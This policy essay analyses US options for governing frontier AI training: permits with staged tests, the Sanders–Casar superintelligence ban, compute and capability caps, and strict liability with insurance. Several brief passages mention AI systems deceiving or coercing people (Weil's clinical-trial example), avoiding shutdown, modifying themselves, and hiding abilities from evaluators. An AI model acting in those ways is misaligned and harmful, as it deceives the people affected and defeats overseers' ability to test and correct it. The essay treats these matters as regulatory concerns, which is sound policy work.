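The applicant would probably submit a safety case at the first gate. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases in terms of deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also applies them to development, including training and fine-tuning. A safety case for training is harder to write because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so the case has to rest on forecasts, results from smaller models and controls on the run itself.

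OpenAI said in September 2026 that safety cases should precede frontier reinforcement-learning runs, but a company that judges its own safety case can start training whenever it is satisfied. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with the California and EU laws, covers models it has deployed externally and only "in some cases" those it uses internally. The developers' proposals for federal law also focus on deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's plan would let the government block or reverse one.

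### An invented application

Suppose a developer called Alder wants to train a model with 8 × 10^26 operations over 120 days. Its previous model completes 40 percent of a standard set of hacking tasks, and Alder forecasts 55 to 70 percent for the new one. As evidence, it submits an outside security audit, its record of past forecasts, and results from trial runs that used a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the planned compute.

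Alder proposes to stop and test the model at 1, 2 and 4 × 10^26 operations. According to the post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's original safety framework also called for tests at least every time effective compute doubled. But if the run proceeds at a steady rate, the tests fall on days 15, 30 and 60, with none in the last 60 days, when Alder uses half of the compute. The panel therefore adds a test on day 90. It approves the run on day 50 of its review, on condition that the model has no internet access and that Alder halts if the score goes above 70 percent.

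On day 90 the model scores 76 percent. Alder pauses training and tells the agency, which can let it resume with a new forecast, tighten the conditions or end the run. If Alder carried on, its managers would risk prison, because the bill makes it a felony to knowingly violate a permit's conditions.

Some developers already promise something similar. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as a common feature of these policies. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria and found many commitments too vague for anyone to predict what the company would do. The best policy scored 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A numerical threshold for halting development would be a substantial change from most of them.

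### Deadlines and defaults

The next table applies the earlier formula to several versions of a permit review.

| Review before each run | Fall in pace, six-month cycle | Fall in pace, two-month cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 60-day limit, developer applies two months early | 0% | 0% |
| 60-day limit, developer applies after finishing its last model | 25% | 50% |
| Separate 60-day reviews for training and then for the weights | 40% | 67% |
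| No limit, decision takes a year | 67% | 86% |

As before, these are upper limits. The short cycle may be more realistic. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's frontier releases at 49 days so far in 2026.

If the regulator must decide by a fixed deadline and the permit is approved by default when it doesn't, the developer can plan around the review. It can apply while its previous run is still going, so the review causes no delay unless the application depends on that run's results. Applications often would depend on them, because the previous model usually provides the best evidence about the next one.

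If reviews have no deadline, or the agency refuses any application it hasn't decided in time, its capacity sets the pace. Suppose ten developers each want to start six runs a year and the agency can decide 20 applications a year. If undecided applications are approved automatically, all 60 runs go ahead and officials have examined only a third of them. If undecided applications are refused or keep waiting, only 20 runs go ahead. The pace then falls by up to two-thirds, though Congress could undo much of that by funding more reviewers.

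The 2024 bill is somewhere between these cases. It sets a deadline but allows for the possibility that the agency will lack the capacity to meet it. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer would have to keep waiting unless the rules granted the application automatically.

Refusals add to the delay. If panels refuse a fraction p of applications and the developer reapplies each time, the average wait is d/(1 − p), where d is the length of one review. If each review takes two months and panels refuse a third of applications, the average wait is three months. This assumes that every panel decides independently, which is roughly what random selection would produce. Under that assumption, a weak application would eventually get through if the developer kept reapplying.

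### Forecasting an untrained model

Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add compute, but they are much worse at predicting which abilities it will gain. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* cites evidence that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully within a fivefold increase in compute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) warns that numerical estimates of some risks have unacceptably large error bars, and recommends working through scenarios instead.

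A regulator could respond by approving a run in stages, with each permit covering training only up to the next stopping point. Testing at every doubling would put at least two tests inside that fivefold increase. Officials would then need to trust the forecast only for the next stage. Staged approval would require more decisions and might leave chips idle, although a developer could sometimes keep training while evaluators test a saved copy.

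The 2024 bill counts poor forecasting against the applicant. This gives developers a reason to forecast better, but it also favours established companies, because a new one has no record of forecasts. If officials took the requirement for a predictive theory literally, they might have to refuse everyone. I think the difficulty of forecasting is a strong argument against relying on one decision before training, but a much weaker one against permits with stopping points.

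### What counts as a run

The Center wrote its bill in early 2024, when pre-training still took most of a model's compute. Suppose Alder finishes its 8 × 10^26 run and then puts the model through ten rounds of reinforcement learning, each using 5 × 10^25 operations. A law that applied a threshold of 10^26 operations to each round separately would require no permits for them. A law that counted all the compute ever used to train the model, as California's does, would require permits for all ten rounds and for every trivial adjustment.

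The bill would require a new permit after a developer substantially changes the model or adds a feature, but Zvi couldn't tell what would count as a feature. A clearer rule might require a new permit once the added compute exceeds a quarter of the amount already approved. Alder would then have to apply again before its fifth round. But no compute rule will match capability closely. Cravath's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) notes that a model's architecture and training methods can greatly change how many operations it needs.

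Alternatively, Alder could apply once a year for a permit covering all its runs, with a total compute budget. This is close to the company licence that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour, and how much it slowed progress would depend mostly on the size of the budget.

Internal use of a finished model needs its own rule. The bill seems to provide one, since it requires a developer to have a permit to hold the weights and makes it an offence to use a frontier model without a permit. Internal use has also come up in the debate over voluntary reviews, where Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asks the administration to consider reviewing "high impact internal deployment".

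### Finding the reviewers

The earlier estimate was that the whole industry would finish 30 to 120 runs a year. If training, weights and deployment each required a separate permit, the agency would have to make 90 to 360 decisions a year. A panel that handles one application at a time and takes 60 days on each can make six decisions a year, so the agency would need 15 to 60 panels. With three members per panel, that is 45 to 180 people, not counting those who run the tests.

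The bill makes the senior posts hard to fill. Nobody in them could own AI stocks or have worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years, and they couldn't lobby for three years after leaving. The bill lets the agency hire faster than usual and pay many staff 150 percent of the normal salary, but that is still far below what frontier developers pay.

Zvi asked someone with political campaign experience to read the bill, and that person objected most to creating a new agency instead of using an existing one. Americans for Responsible Innovation would rely on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal government's AI testing centre, until Congress creates a dedicated agency with the right staff. AI CERTs (2026), a training vendor's news site, reports that CAISI claims more than 40 completed evaluations. If so, its total to date is well under half of the lowest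 annual estimate above, and a permit decision involves more than an evaluation.

LawAI's *How to Count AIs* describes a government plan to hire about 1,000 technical fellows a year across federal departments, for terms of one or two years. Some could review permits, but they would leave at about the time they became good at it. A fast track for some applications would help more. The bill offers a form of less than two pages for narrow systems such as weather forecasting models, and an agency could use a similar form for small changes to models it has already examined.

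### Whether American courts would uphold a permit

Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint stops speech before it happens, and courts rarely allow one. The objection holds only if training a model is a form of speech.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects AI algorithms but not model weights. They draw on a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring a licence to export his encryption program. The courts sided with him at first, but the appeals judges did not treat all software as expression, and their decision is not binding. Weights are billions of numbers that instruct a computer and that no person reads. A permit that leaves researchers free to publish their methods should therefore be easier to defend than a law that classifies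 AI research, which would require the government to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

Even if a court decided that training deserved some protection, a permit requirement could survive with the right procedures. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law partly because it guaranteed neither a quick decision nor prompt access to a judge. The Court has since rejected licences that give officials unlimited discretion. The bill's 60-day deadline and appeals process would help the government defend it in court, but the bill sets no pass mark and awards points for reputation, which would weaken that defence. An open-ended review with refusal by default would slow developers most but would be the hardest version to defend.

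Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that a permit system would therefore need a new statute, and that a president could not create one by executive order. The 2024 bill states that Congress intends to delegate broad powers, which should satisfy the doctrine. Opponents could still argue that Congress had given the agency too little guidance, but the Supreme Court last struck down a federal law on this ground in 1935 and rejected another such challenge in 2025.

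Two other clauses in the bill add legal risk, and a drafter could drop both without weakening the permit itself. Under the first, if the agency tightened a definition or a scoring rule, a court could set the change aside only on "clear and convincing evidence" that setting it aside posed no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. The second would let the agency reissue a rule that Congress had rejected after changing one threshold by 20 percent. Zvi, who broadly supports the bill, would delete the second clause.

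Speed is a bigger problem for Mark and Scher. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more. A leading developer that released a model every 49 days would release about seven in a year. The bill would let urgent rules skip the usual 60-day wait for congressional review, but that wait is a small part of the total. Congress could write the first thresholds and criteria into the statute so that permitting could begin before the agency finished its own rules.

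Mark and Scher see little danger from due process claims, but they advise lawmakers to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If a company that meets the published criteria has a right to a permit, it can demand reasons and a hearing when the agency refuses. If the permit is discretionary, its due process claim is weaker, but the First Amendment objection to unlimited discretion is stronger. A permit that Congress created, with written criteria, a deadline and prompt access to a judge, would probably survive in court. However, no American court has ruled on a training permit, and Mark and Scher support this kind of regulation, so their confidence deserves somewhat less weight.

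## Legal ceilings on training compute and capability

A legal ceiling forbids training runs above a stated amount of compute, or models above a stated level of capability, however good the developer's safety case. Under a permit system, by contrast, the agency can approve any run if the safety case persuades it. The main American proposal for a legal ceiling, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, combines a permanent ceiling on capability with a temporary one on compute.

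### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In late September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders (I-Vt.) and Representative Greg Casar (D-Texas) introduced a bill, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, that would ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, counts overthrowing the federal government as disempowerment.

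The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI", a much larger category. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that this generally means any system trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations, the same figure the EU uses. Counting both kinds closes a loophole, because chips can do some AI arithmetic in integers. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not already released.

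The threshold is low by current standards. GPT-4 passed it in 2023, and Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024. A graduate student who fine-tuned that model during the pause would apparently break the law. A developer that retrained a released model to fix a security flaw would too, unless the final text exempted repairs.

The pause would start at once and last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules. For comparison, Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later but had no director until January 2012. Writing rules often takes another year or more, so a pause of at least two years seems likely. The president could lengthen the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by declaring a small department fully staffed.

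After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The charter resembles the company licence that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. The bill's lasting effect on the pace of AI progress depends mainly on whether developers have to wait for an answer to their plans, which the department would decide in its rules.

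The penalties are far heavier than those in the state laws. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and that companies could forfeit assets and intellectual property. Others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. The sponsors also propose a "corporate death penalty", which would force a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

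A developer could treat a $1 million fine as a cost of doing business, but it could not treat these penalties that way. Prosecutors may hesitate to use them, however. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after its indictment in 2002, and the Justice Department afterwards often preferred settlements that kept large companies in business. For a company that serves hundreds of millions of people, the prison terms and the power to withdraw a charter are probably more credible threats than dissolution.

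The bill's international clause makes it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls to prevent its development abroad. The domestic pause would take effect regardless of progress on these measures. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom has the same aim. By the earlier calculation about rivals, an American pause would hold back the frontier only until a foreign developer caught up, though export controls on chips could delay that.

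### Knowing in advance what the law forbids

A developer can easily tell in advance whether a training run will use 10^25 operations, because it chooses the number of chips and the length of the run. It can also stop the run before reaching that threshold. Regulators could settle the remaining questions about what to count, such as whether to include failed runs and the compute used to generate synthetic data.

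Officials would find it much harder to know whether a planned model will be a superintelligence. Suppose they list 100 cognitive tasks, and a model beats the median adult at 70 of them, the median professional at 45 and the best specialist at 10. Whether it exceeds human performance in "most" domains depends on which humans officials compare it with and which tasks they list. A list heavy in mathematics and programming would favour the model.

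*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill from early September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains, including systems that someone could easily modify to do so. The version they introduced three weeks later raised the threshold by requiring a system to exceed human performance in most domains, which is no easier to measure.

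The other definition has a worse problem, because nobody can directly test whether a model could disempower humanity. Evaluators would have to infer this from narrower abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and avoiding shutdown, and they could reasonably disagree about whether those abilities together would be enough.

The bill sets an earlier limit on such abilities. Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that he also said the bill targets recursive self-improvement. These characteristics are easier to test for than superintelligence, but banning them may cover too many systems. The sponsors state in their press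 release that existing models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into better AI. If they are right, the precursor ban, read strictly, could cover today's frontier models, which would put the permanent ceiling below the current frontier.

The recklessness standard gives developers some protection, because in American criminal law a reckless person usually knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it. A developer surprised by a model's abilities would therefore have a defence, but one whose own forecast gave a 20 percent chance of exceeding the limit might not. This gives developers a reason not to make forecasts, although courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

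Defendants would also argue that the definition is too vague for a criminal law. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a sentencing clause about crimes that posed a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges could not tell how to estimate the risk or how much of it was enough. Defendants could raise the same objection to a ban on systems that could disempower humanity. Congress could avoid most of the problem by letting the department publish a list of tests and scores, and making it a crime only to exceed those scores. The objection would not apply to the compute threshold.

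### Two numerical caps

The Sanders–Casar bill would cap training at 10^25 operations only during the pause. Afterwards, developers would need permission to exceed that number. Two other proposals would set lasting caps, which differ by a factor of a thousand.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by MIRI's governance team, proposes the lower cap. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and any further training of an existing model that uses more than 10^23. Smaller runs down to 10^22 would be legal but monitored. GPT-4 used about twenty times the main limit, so the cap would prevent anyone from training even a 2023 frontier model with 2023 methods.

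Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes the higher ceiling in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would cap training at 10^27 operations and the running of a system at 10^20 operations per second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The cap on running speed also limits the gains from longer reasoning, which a training cap does not cover.

Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 FLOP was above the largest training runs when he published it. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released a few months later, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute grows 5× a year, the leading developer would take about five months to double that and reach the cap. A government that adopted the cap today might therefore need a rule for existing models that already exceed it.

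Either number would be simple to put into an American statute. Congress could define a training run, say which operations count, and make it an offence to exceed the limit or knowingly supply the chips for a run that does. Congress would probably have to pass such a statute to carry out the MIRI draft even after the United States had joined the agreement, because a treaty between governments doesn't usually create crimes for private companies. It passed a law of this kind in 1998 to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Aguirre's limit on running a system would also require inspectors to know how many chips were serving one system at a given moment.

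### How much a fixed cap slows progress

If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3× a year, effective compute grows 15× a year. A cap that stopped training compute from growing would reduce that to 3×. Capability has tended to rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. On that scale, capability under the cap would advance at ln 3/ln 15, or 41 percent, of its previous pace, a slowdown of 59 percent.

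More generally, if compute grows by a factor C each year and efficiency by a factor E, the slowdown is

ln C / (ln C + ln E).

Faster efficiency growth makes the cap less effective. If efficiency grows 6× a year, the slowdown falls to 47 percent. The table covers the range of estimates given earlier. Its last column assumes that the cap also halves efficiency's logarithmic growth rate, so that 3× a year becomes about 1.7×.

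| Efficiency growth without a cap | Slowdown if efficiency growth continues | Slowdown if efficiency growth halves |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 70% | 85% |
| 3× a year | 59% | 80% |
| 6× a year | 47% | 74% |
| 10× a year | 41% | 71% |
| 50× a year | 29% | 65% |

With Epoch AI's best guess of 10×, progress on its index would fall from the current 14 points a year to about 8 if efficiency growth continued at its current pace, or about 4 if that pace halved. The loss would grow every year the cap stayed in place, unlike the loss from a one-off delay.

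The calculation assumes that the cap constrains training from the first day and covers everyone. A cap set ten times above the current frontier would have no effect for about 17 months at present growth. The calculation also assumes that compute would otherwise have kept growing 5× a year. If chip supply soon limits that growth to 2.5× a year, and efficiency still grows 3× a year, the same cap slows progress by 45 percent rather than 59 percent, because some of the slowdown would have happened anyway.

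A cap on each run would also leave developers free to use their other chips for research. If that research raised efficiency growth from 3× to 5× a year, the slowdown would shrink from 59 to 41 percent. Efficiency would have to grow 15× a year to cancel the cap's effect.

### Whether better methods need more compute

These results depend most on the assumption that efficiency keeps improving at its previous rate when compute stops growing. There is evidence for and against this assumption.

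The transformer experiments described earlier suggest that efficiency growth depends partly on larger runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes a similar dependence in its model of future progress. If compute growth slows as the paper projects, AI systems that can complete month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability arrive about seven years later than the current trend implies. That delay follows largely from the assumed dependence, so it shows how much the assumption matters but is not evidence that it is correct.

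Barnett found evidence for the opposite view in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). He listed 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute each took to develop. About half would still have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

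These findings can be reconciled, because researchers can discover a method on a small number of chips even if most of its benefit appears only in a large run. A cap would then allow much of the discovery but remove part of the benefit. Barnett's list also includes only ideas that worked, so it omits the compute researchers used on failures, and his compute estimates for the most demanding innovations doubled each year. The last column of the table may therefore be more accurate than the middle one, but nobody has observed a frontier developer working under a fixed cap.

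Because of this uncertainty, MIRI's draft agreement limits the size of training runs and also restricts some research into better methods. In the United States, restricting research would be legally much riskier than capping training runs, for the First Amendment reasons that Mark and Scher give.

### Why the number would have to fall

A fixed cap slows the growth of capability but doesn't stop it. To hold capability constant, the government would have to divide the cap each year by that year's growth in efficiency. The table starts from a cap of 10^25 operations and gives the cap that would keep the best permitted model equally capable. The figures in brackets are the number of H100 chips needed to reach the cap in 100 days at 40 percent of peak speed.

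| Years after adoption | Efficiency grows 3× a year | Efficiency grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 (2,900 chips) | 10^25 (2,900 chips) |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 (960 chips) | 10^24 (290 chips) |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 (110 chips) | 10^22 (3 chips) |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 (12 chips) | 10^20 (one chip for three days) |

The table's last rows are extrapolations, and efficiency can't improve forever. Still, a law that at first covers a handful of companies could have to cover university departments within a few years, and hobbyists after that. The relevant rate is that of catch-up progress, which MIRI estimates at 60× a year, so a cap that kept pace with it would have to fall even faster than the table shows.

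The Sanders–Casar bill allows for this by having the secretary of the new department adjust the threshold every year. But there would be no secretary for at least the first part of the pause, so developers could keep improving models just below 10^25 operations. If the best current models used about 10^27, efficiency growth of 10× a year would let a legal model match them in two years. At 3× a year, it would take a little over four years.

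A secretary who wanted to favour industry could also raise the ceiling. Congress could limit that discretion by writing a schedule into the law, such as a cut of two-thirds every year, but the schedule would depend on a growth rate that researchers can't yet estimate to within a factor of ten.

### A ceiling on capability

Regulators would not need to lower a ceiling on capability itself as training becomes more efficient, because a model that reached the forbidden level would be illegal however little compute it took to train. Such a ceiling would also allow harmless large models, such as one trained only to forecast the weather. It would cover gains from post-training, better tools and longer reasoning, which a count of training operations can miss.

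The weakness of a capability ceiling is that a model's measured capability depends on how it is tested. Suppose the law forbids any model that completes more than 70 percent of a standard set of hacking tasks. A developer measures its model at 66 percent, but government evaluators give the model better software tools and more time for each task, and measure 74 percent. Both tested the model honestly. A court would have to decide how much help counts as part of the model, and a better tool invented the following month could put a model already in use over the limit.

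Developers could also make a model look weaker than it is. They might leave hacking examples out of its training until after the test, or train it to refuse the tasks, which hides an ability without removing it. Evaluators would have to keep the tasks secret and replace them regularly, and after each replacement people would dispute again whether 70 percent on the new set shows the same ability as 70 percent on the old one.

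A compute ceiling avoids most of these disputes because measuring compute does not require judging what the model can do. The developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, and an inspector can compare that figure with the number of chips, the electricity they used and the length of the run. A developer can still lie about how it used its chips, so the law would need some form of monitoring.

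Compute caps also have an advantage in timing, because a developer that crosses a capability ceiling already has the forbidden model, and the state must then make sure it deletes every copy. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the department would supervise the destruction of a superintelligence, but a model that could disempower humanity might be difficult to destroy. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting the capability limit well below the dangerous level and requiring tests during training, as the permit bill does. A compute cap could serve as the outer limit in case the tests missed something.

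### Lost benefits and a sudden jump

Opponents of a cap object that it gives up the benefits of better models, such as new drugs and more productive businesses. MIRI's draft agreement acknowledges that its plan would give up America's technological lead, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. It argues that racing towards superintelligence is more dangerous still. People who think that danger is remote will find these sacrifices too great, and changing the design of a cap can't settle the disagreement.

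However, a cap can be designed to preserve some of AI's benefits. Casar says that the bill would not pause all AI, and he expects the technology to produce medical breakthroughs. Some of the best scientific systems need relatively little training compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins and led to a Nobel Prize, took about 3 × 10^21 training operations by Epoch AI's estimate, below even the level at which MIRI would begin monitoring. Companies could also keep finding uses for the models they already have. These points don't fully answer the objection, because general models now do research that specialised ones can't, and a cap at 10^24 or 10^25 operations would stop most of their improvement.

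Another objection is that chips and data centres would accumulate while the cap limited training, and developers could use them all at once when the cap ended. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023) made a related argument. It favoured starting the transition to very capable AI early, partly because less unused compute would then be available to speed it up.

On the earlier figures, compute would otherwise grow 5× a year, so lifting a fixed cap after three years would let developers increase their largest run by a factor of 125. With efficiency growing 3× a year, the frontier would have gained about 17 points on Epoch AI's index during the cap instead of 42. Once the cap was lifted, the frontier could gain the missing 25 points within a few development cycles. A falling cap that held capability constant would allow a larger jump when lifted, because it would also have held back the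 gains from three years of better methods. The frontier could then jump the full 42 points, with effective compute rising more than 3,000-fold.

These are worst cases. Companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them for training, although they would still need many to serve customers. Engineers would also need time to make a training run work at a hundred times the size of any they had tried before. The jump would at most return capability to where it would have been without the law. Supporters of a cap can fairly say that society would have had three more years to prepare. But society would lose the chance to learn from each intermediate model's failures before the next one arrived.

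A government could also lift the cap gradually. With efficiency growing 3× a year, a limit that doubled annually would let effective compute grow 6× a year, about two-thirds of the old pace. Regulators could stop raising the limit if a new model caused trouble. The Sanders–Casar bill has a cruder version of this, since companies leaving the pause would still need charters and approvals. But a gradual exit works only if the law stays in force throughout. If a later Congress repealed the cap or a court struck it down, developers could immediately start their largest possible runs.

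## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

Strict liability lets a developer train any model it likes but makes it pay for any harm afterwards, whereas a ceiling stops a training run before anything has gone wrong. How much strict liability slows progress depends on what share of a catastrophe's costs the developer would actually have to pay.

### Negligence and strict liability

American courts usually judge accidents by negligence, which requires an injured person to show that the defendant was careless. *Unsettled Law* (2024) describes one common test, the Learned Hand formula. A party is liable if the precaution it skipped would have cost less than the size of the harm multiplied by its likelihood.

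Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm, an expected loss of $10 million. A $4 million safety test would halve that chance, so a developer that skipped the test would be negligent. A developer that ran it would owe nothing if the accident happened anyway, and the public would bear the remaining expected loss of $5 million. Strict liability shifts that expected loss to the developer, which then has to decide whether the model is worth releasing.

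Courts applying negligence law rarely consider whether a developer should have built a system at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that an injured person must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and that not building the system doesn't qualify. Negligence liability can therefore make a developer more careful with each model, but it gives the developer little reason to build fewer models.

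Some activities already carry strict liability. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. If the tiger bites someone's hand, its owner has to pay for the injury, even if the cage was well built.

### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil combines strict liability with compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages.

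Courts could apply strict liability by treating the training and deployment of unpredictable, uncontrollable AI systems as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. The doctrine covers uncommon activities that pose a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Developers could argue that AI is common because hundreds of millions of people use it, though very few companies train frontier models. A legislature could settle the matter by specifying which harms the rule covers.

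Weil would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, when a small accident reveals that the developer ran a much larger risk. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and uses deception and coercion to recruit participants. A hundred of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each of the hundred would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages.

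That is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy due process. It had upheld a multiple of 526 in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. Weil acknowledges the courts' reluctance and adds that current law requires malice or recklessness. He thinks legislation is the more likely route to change. A legislature could drop the malice or recklessness requirement, but it couldn't override a constitutional limit on the size of awards.

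The insurance requirement would grow with a model's dangerous capabilities, as forecast before training or measured before deployment. A developer that could neither find an affordable policy nor raise enough money to insure itself would have to wait. Weil wants insurers involved because executives may underrate the risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that can't be held liable has little to insure.

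### When the harm exceeds the company's value

Suppose a developer's models have a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. If the company is worth $1 trillion, its shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so its expected liability is $1 billion a year. A company worth A that risks a larger harm H weighs only A/H of that harm, here a tenth. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

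Even a tenth may be too high. If the catastrophe would ruin the company anyway, because customers fled or the government shut it down, its owners would lose their $1 trillion without a lawsuit, and liability would add nothing to the deterrent. Victims would also collect much less than $1 trillion, since most of a developer's market value comes from expected future profits. An October opinion article in Common Dreams cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable. In a bankruptcy, the infrastructure suppliers could compete with victims for the remaining assets.

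After an extinction there would be nobody to sue, so the expected liability for the event itself is zero.

The table shows how the usual remedies change the first calculation. The near-miss rows assume a 5 percent chance each year of a smaller accident that leads to punitive damages.

| Rule for a company worth $1 trillion | Expected liability per year | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability alone | $1 billion | 10% |
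| With $20 billion of compulsory insurance | $1.02 billion | 10.2% |
| With a $100 billion bond | $1 billion | 10% |
| With near-miss damages of $20 billion | $2 billion | 20% |
| With near-miss damages of $180 billion | $10 billion | 100% |

Insurance adds little here because the policy is so small relative to the company. It would matter more for a start-up worth $10 billion, because it would triple the start-up's expected liability from $10 million to $30 million. Insurance also makes companies start paying before any harm occurs, since the premium is due every year.

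A bond is money the developer sets aside in advance so that victims get something, but it comes out of assets the company already stood to lose if held liable. If tying up $100 billion costs 3 percent a year, the developer pays $3 billion a year whether or not it is careful. The bond therefore works much like a tax, unless safer companies can post smaller ones.

Near-miss damages could close the gap, but only if near misses are common enough. If they happen with probability q each year and cost the company D each time, they add qD to its expected liability. If q is below 0.9 percent, D would have to exceed the company's entire value to supply the missing $9 billion. Near misses must therefore be at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe. Weil accepts that his scheme works badly if near misses are rare. He also worries that developers would learn to prevent small accidents without reducing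 the risk of catastrophe, so he would reserve the damages for cases where the same precautions reduce both.

Near-miss damages are the only remedy in the table that could make a developer take the risk of extinction into account, because the developer would pay them before any extinction happened. An insurer would charge nothing to cover extinction, since nobody would survive to make a claim.

### The Price-Anderson Act

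Congress dealt with a similar gap in 1957, when it wanted private companies to build nuclear reactors. A government study that year estimated that a severe accident could cause up to $7 billion of property damage, but private insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. The Price-Anderson Act required operators of large plants to buy that cover and added up to $500 million from the government. It capped total liability at the combined $560 million, which was 8 percent of the study's highest estimate.

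Congress later replaced most of the government's share with industry money. A large plant now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. For a severe accident, operators also give up most defences based on fault, so the system works much like strict liability up to the cap. In 2024 Congress extended the Act to the end of 2065.

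Supporters credit the cap with letting the industry grow. Manufacturers had warned in the 1950s that they would not risk unlimited liability. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that Duke would probably have been unable to complete the disputed plants without the Act. Much of this evidence comes from companies that wanted the cap, and reactor orders nearly stopped in the 1970s while it was still in force. Still, few companies would take on a new technology whose worst accident could cost more than they owned. Without a cap or government cover, a requirement to insure against the full harm might have kept the industry from starting.

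Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, draws on this history in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). He would make frontier developers strictly and exclusively liable for catastrophes, up to a cap well above what they could pay themselves, and require them to carry insurance. Exclusive liability means victims can't also sue the developer's suppliers or customers, which reduces litigation. The cap helps keep premiums affordable, and he thinks AI's wider benefits justify doing so.

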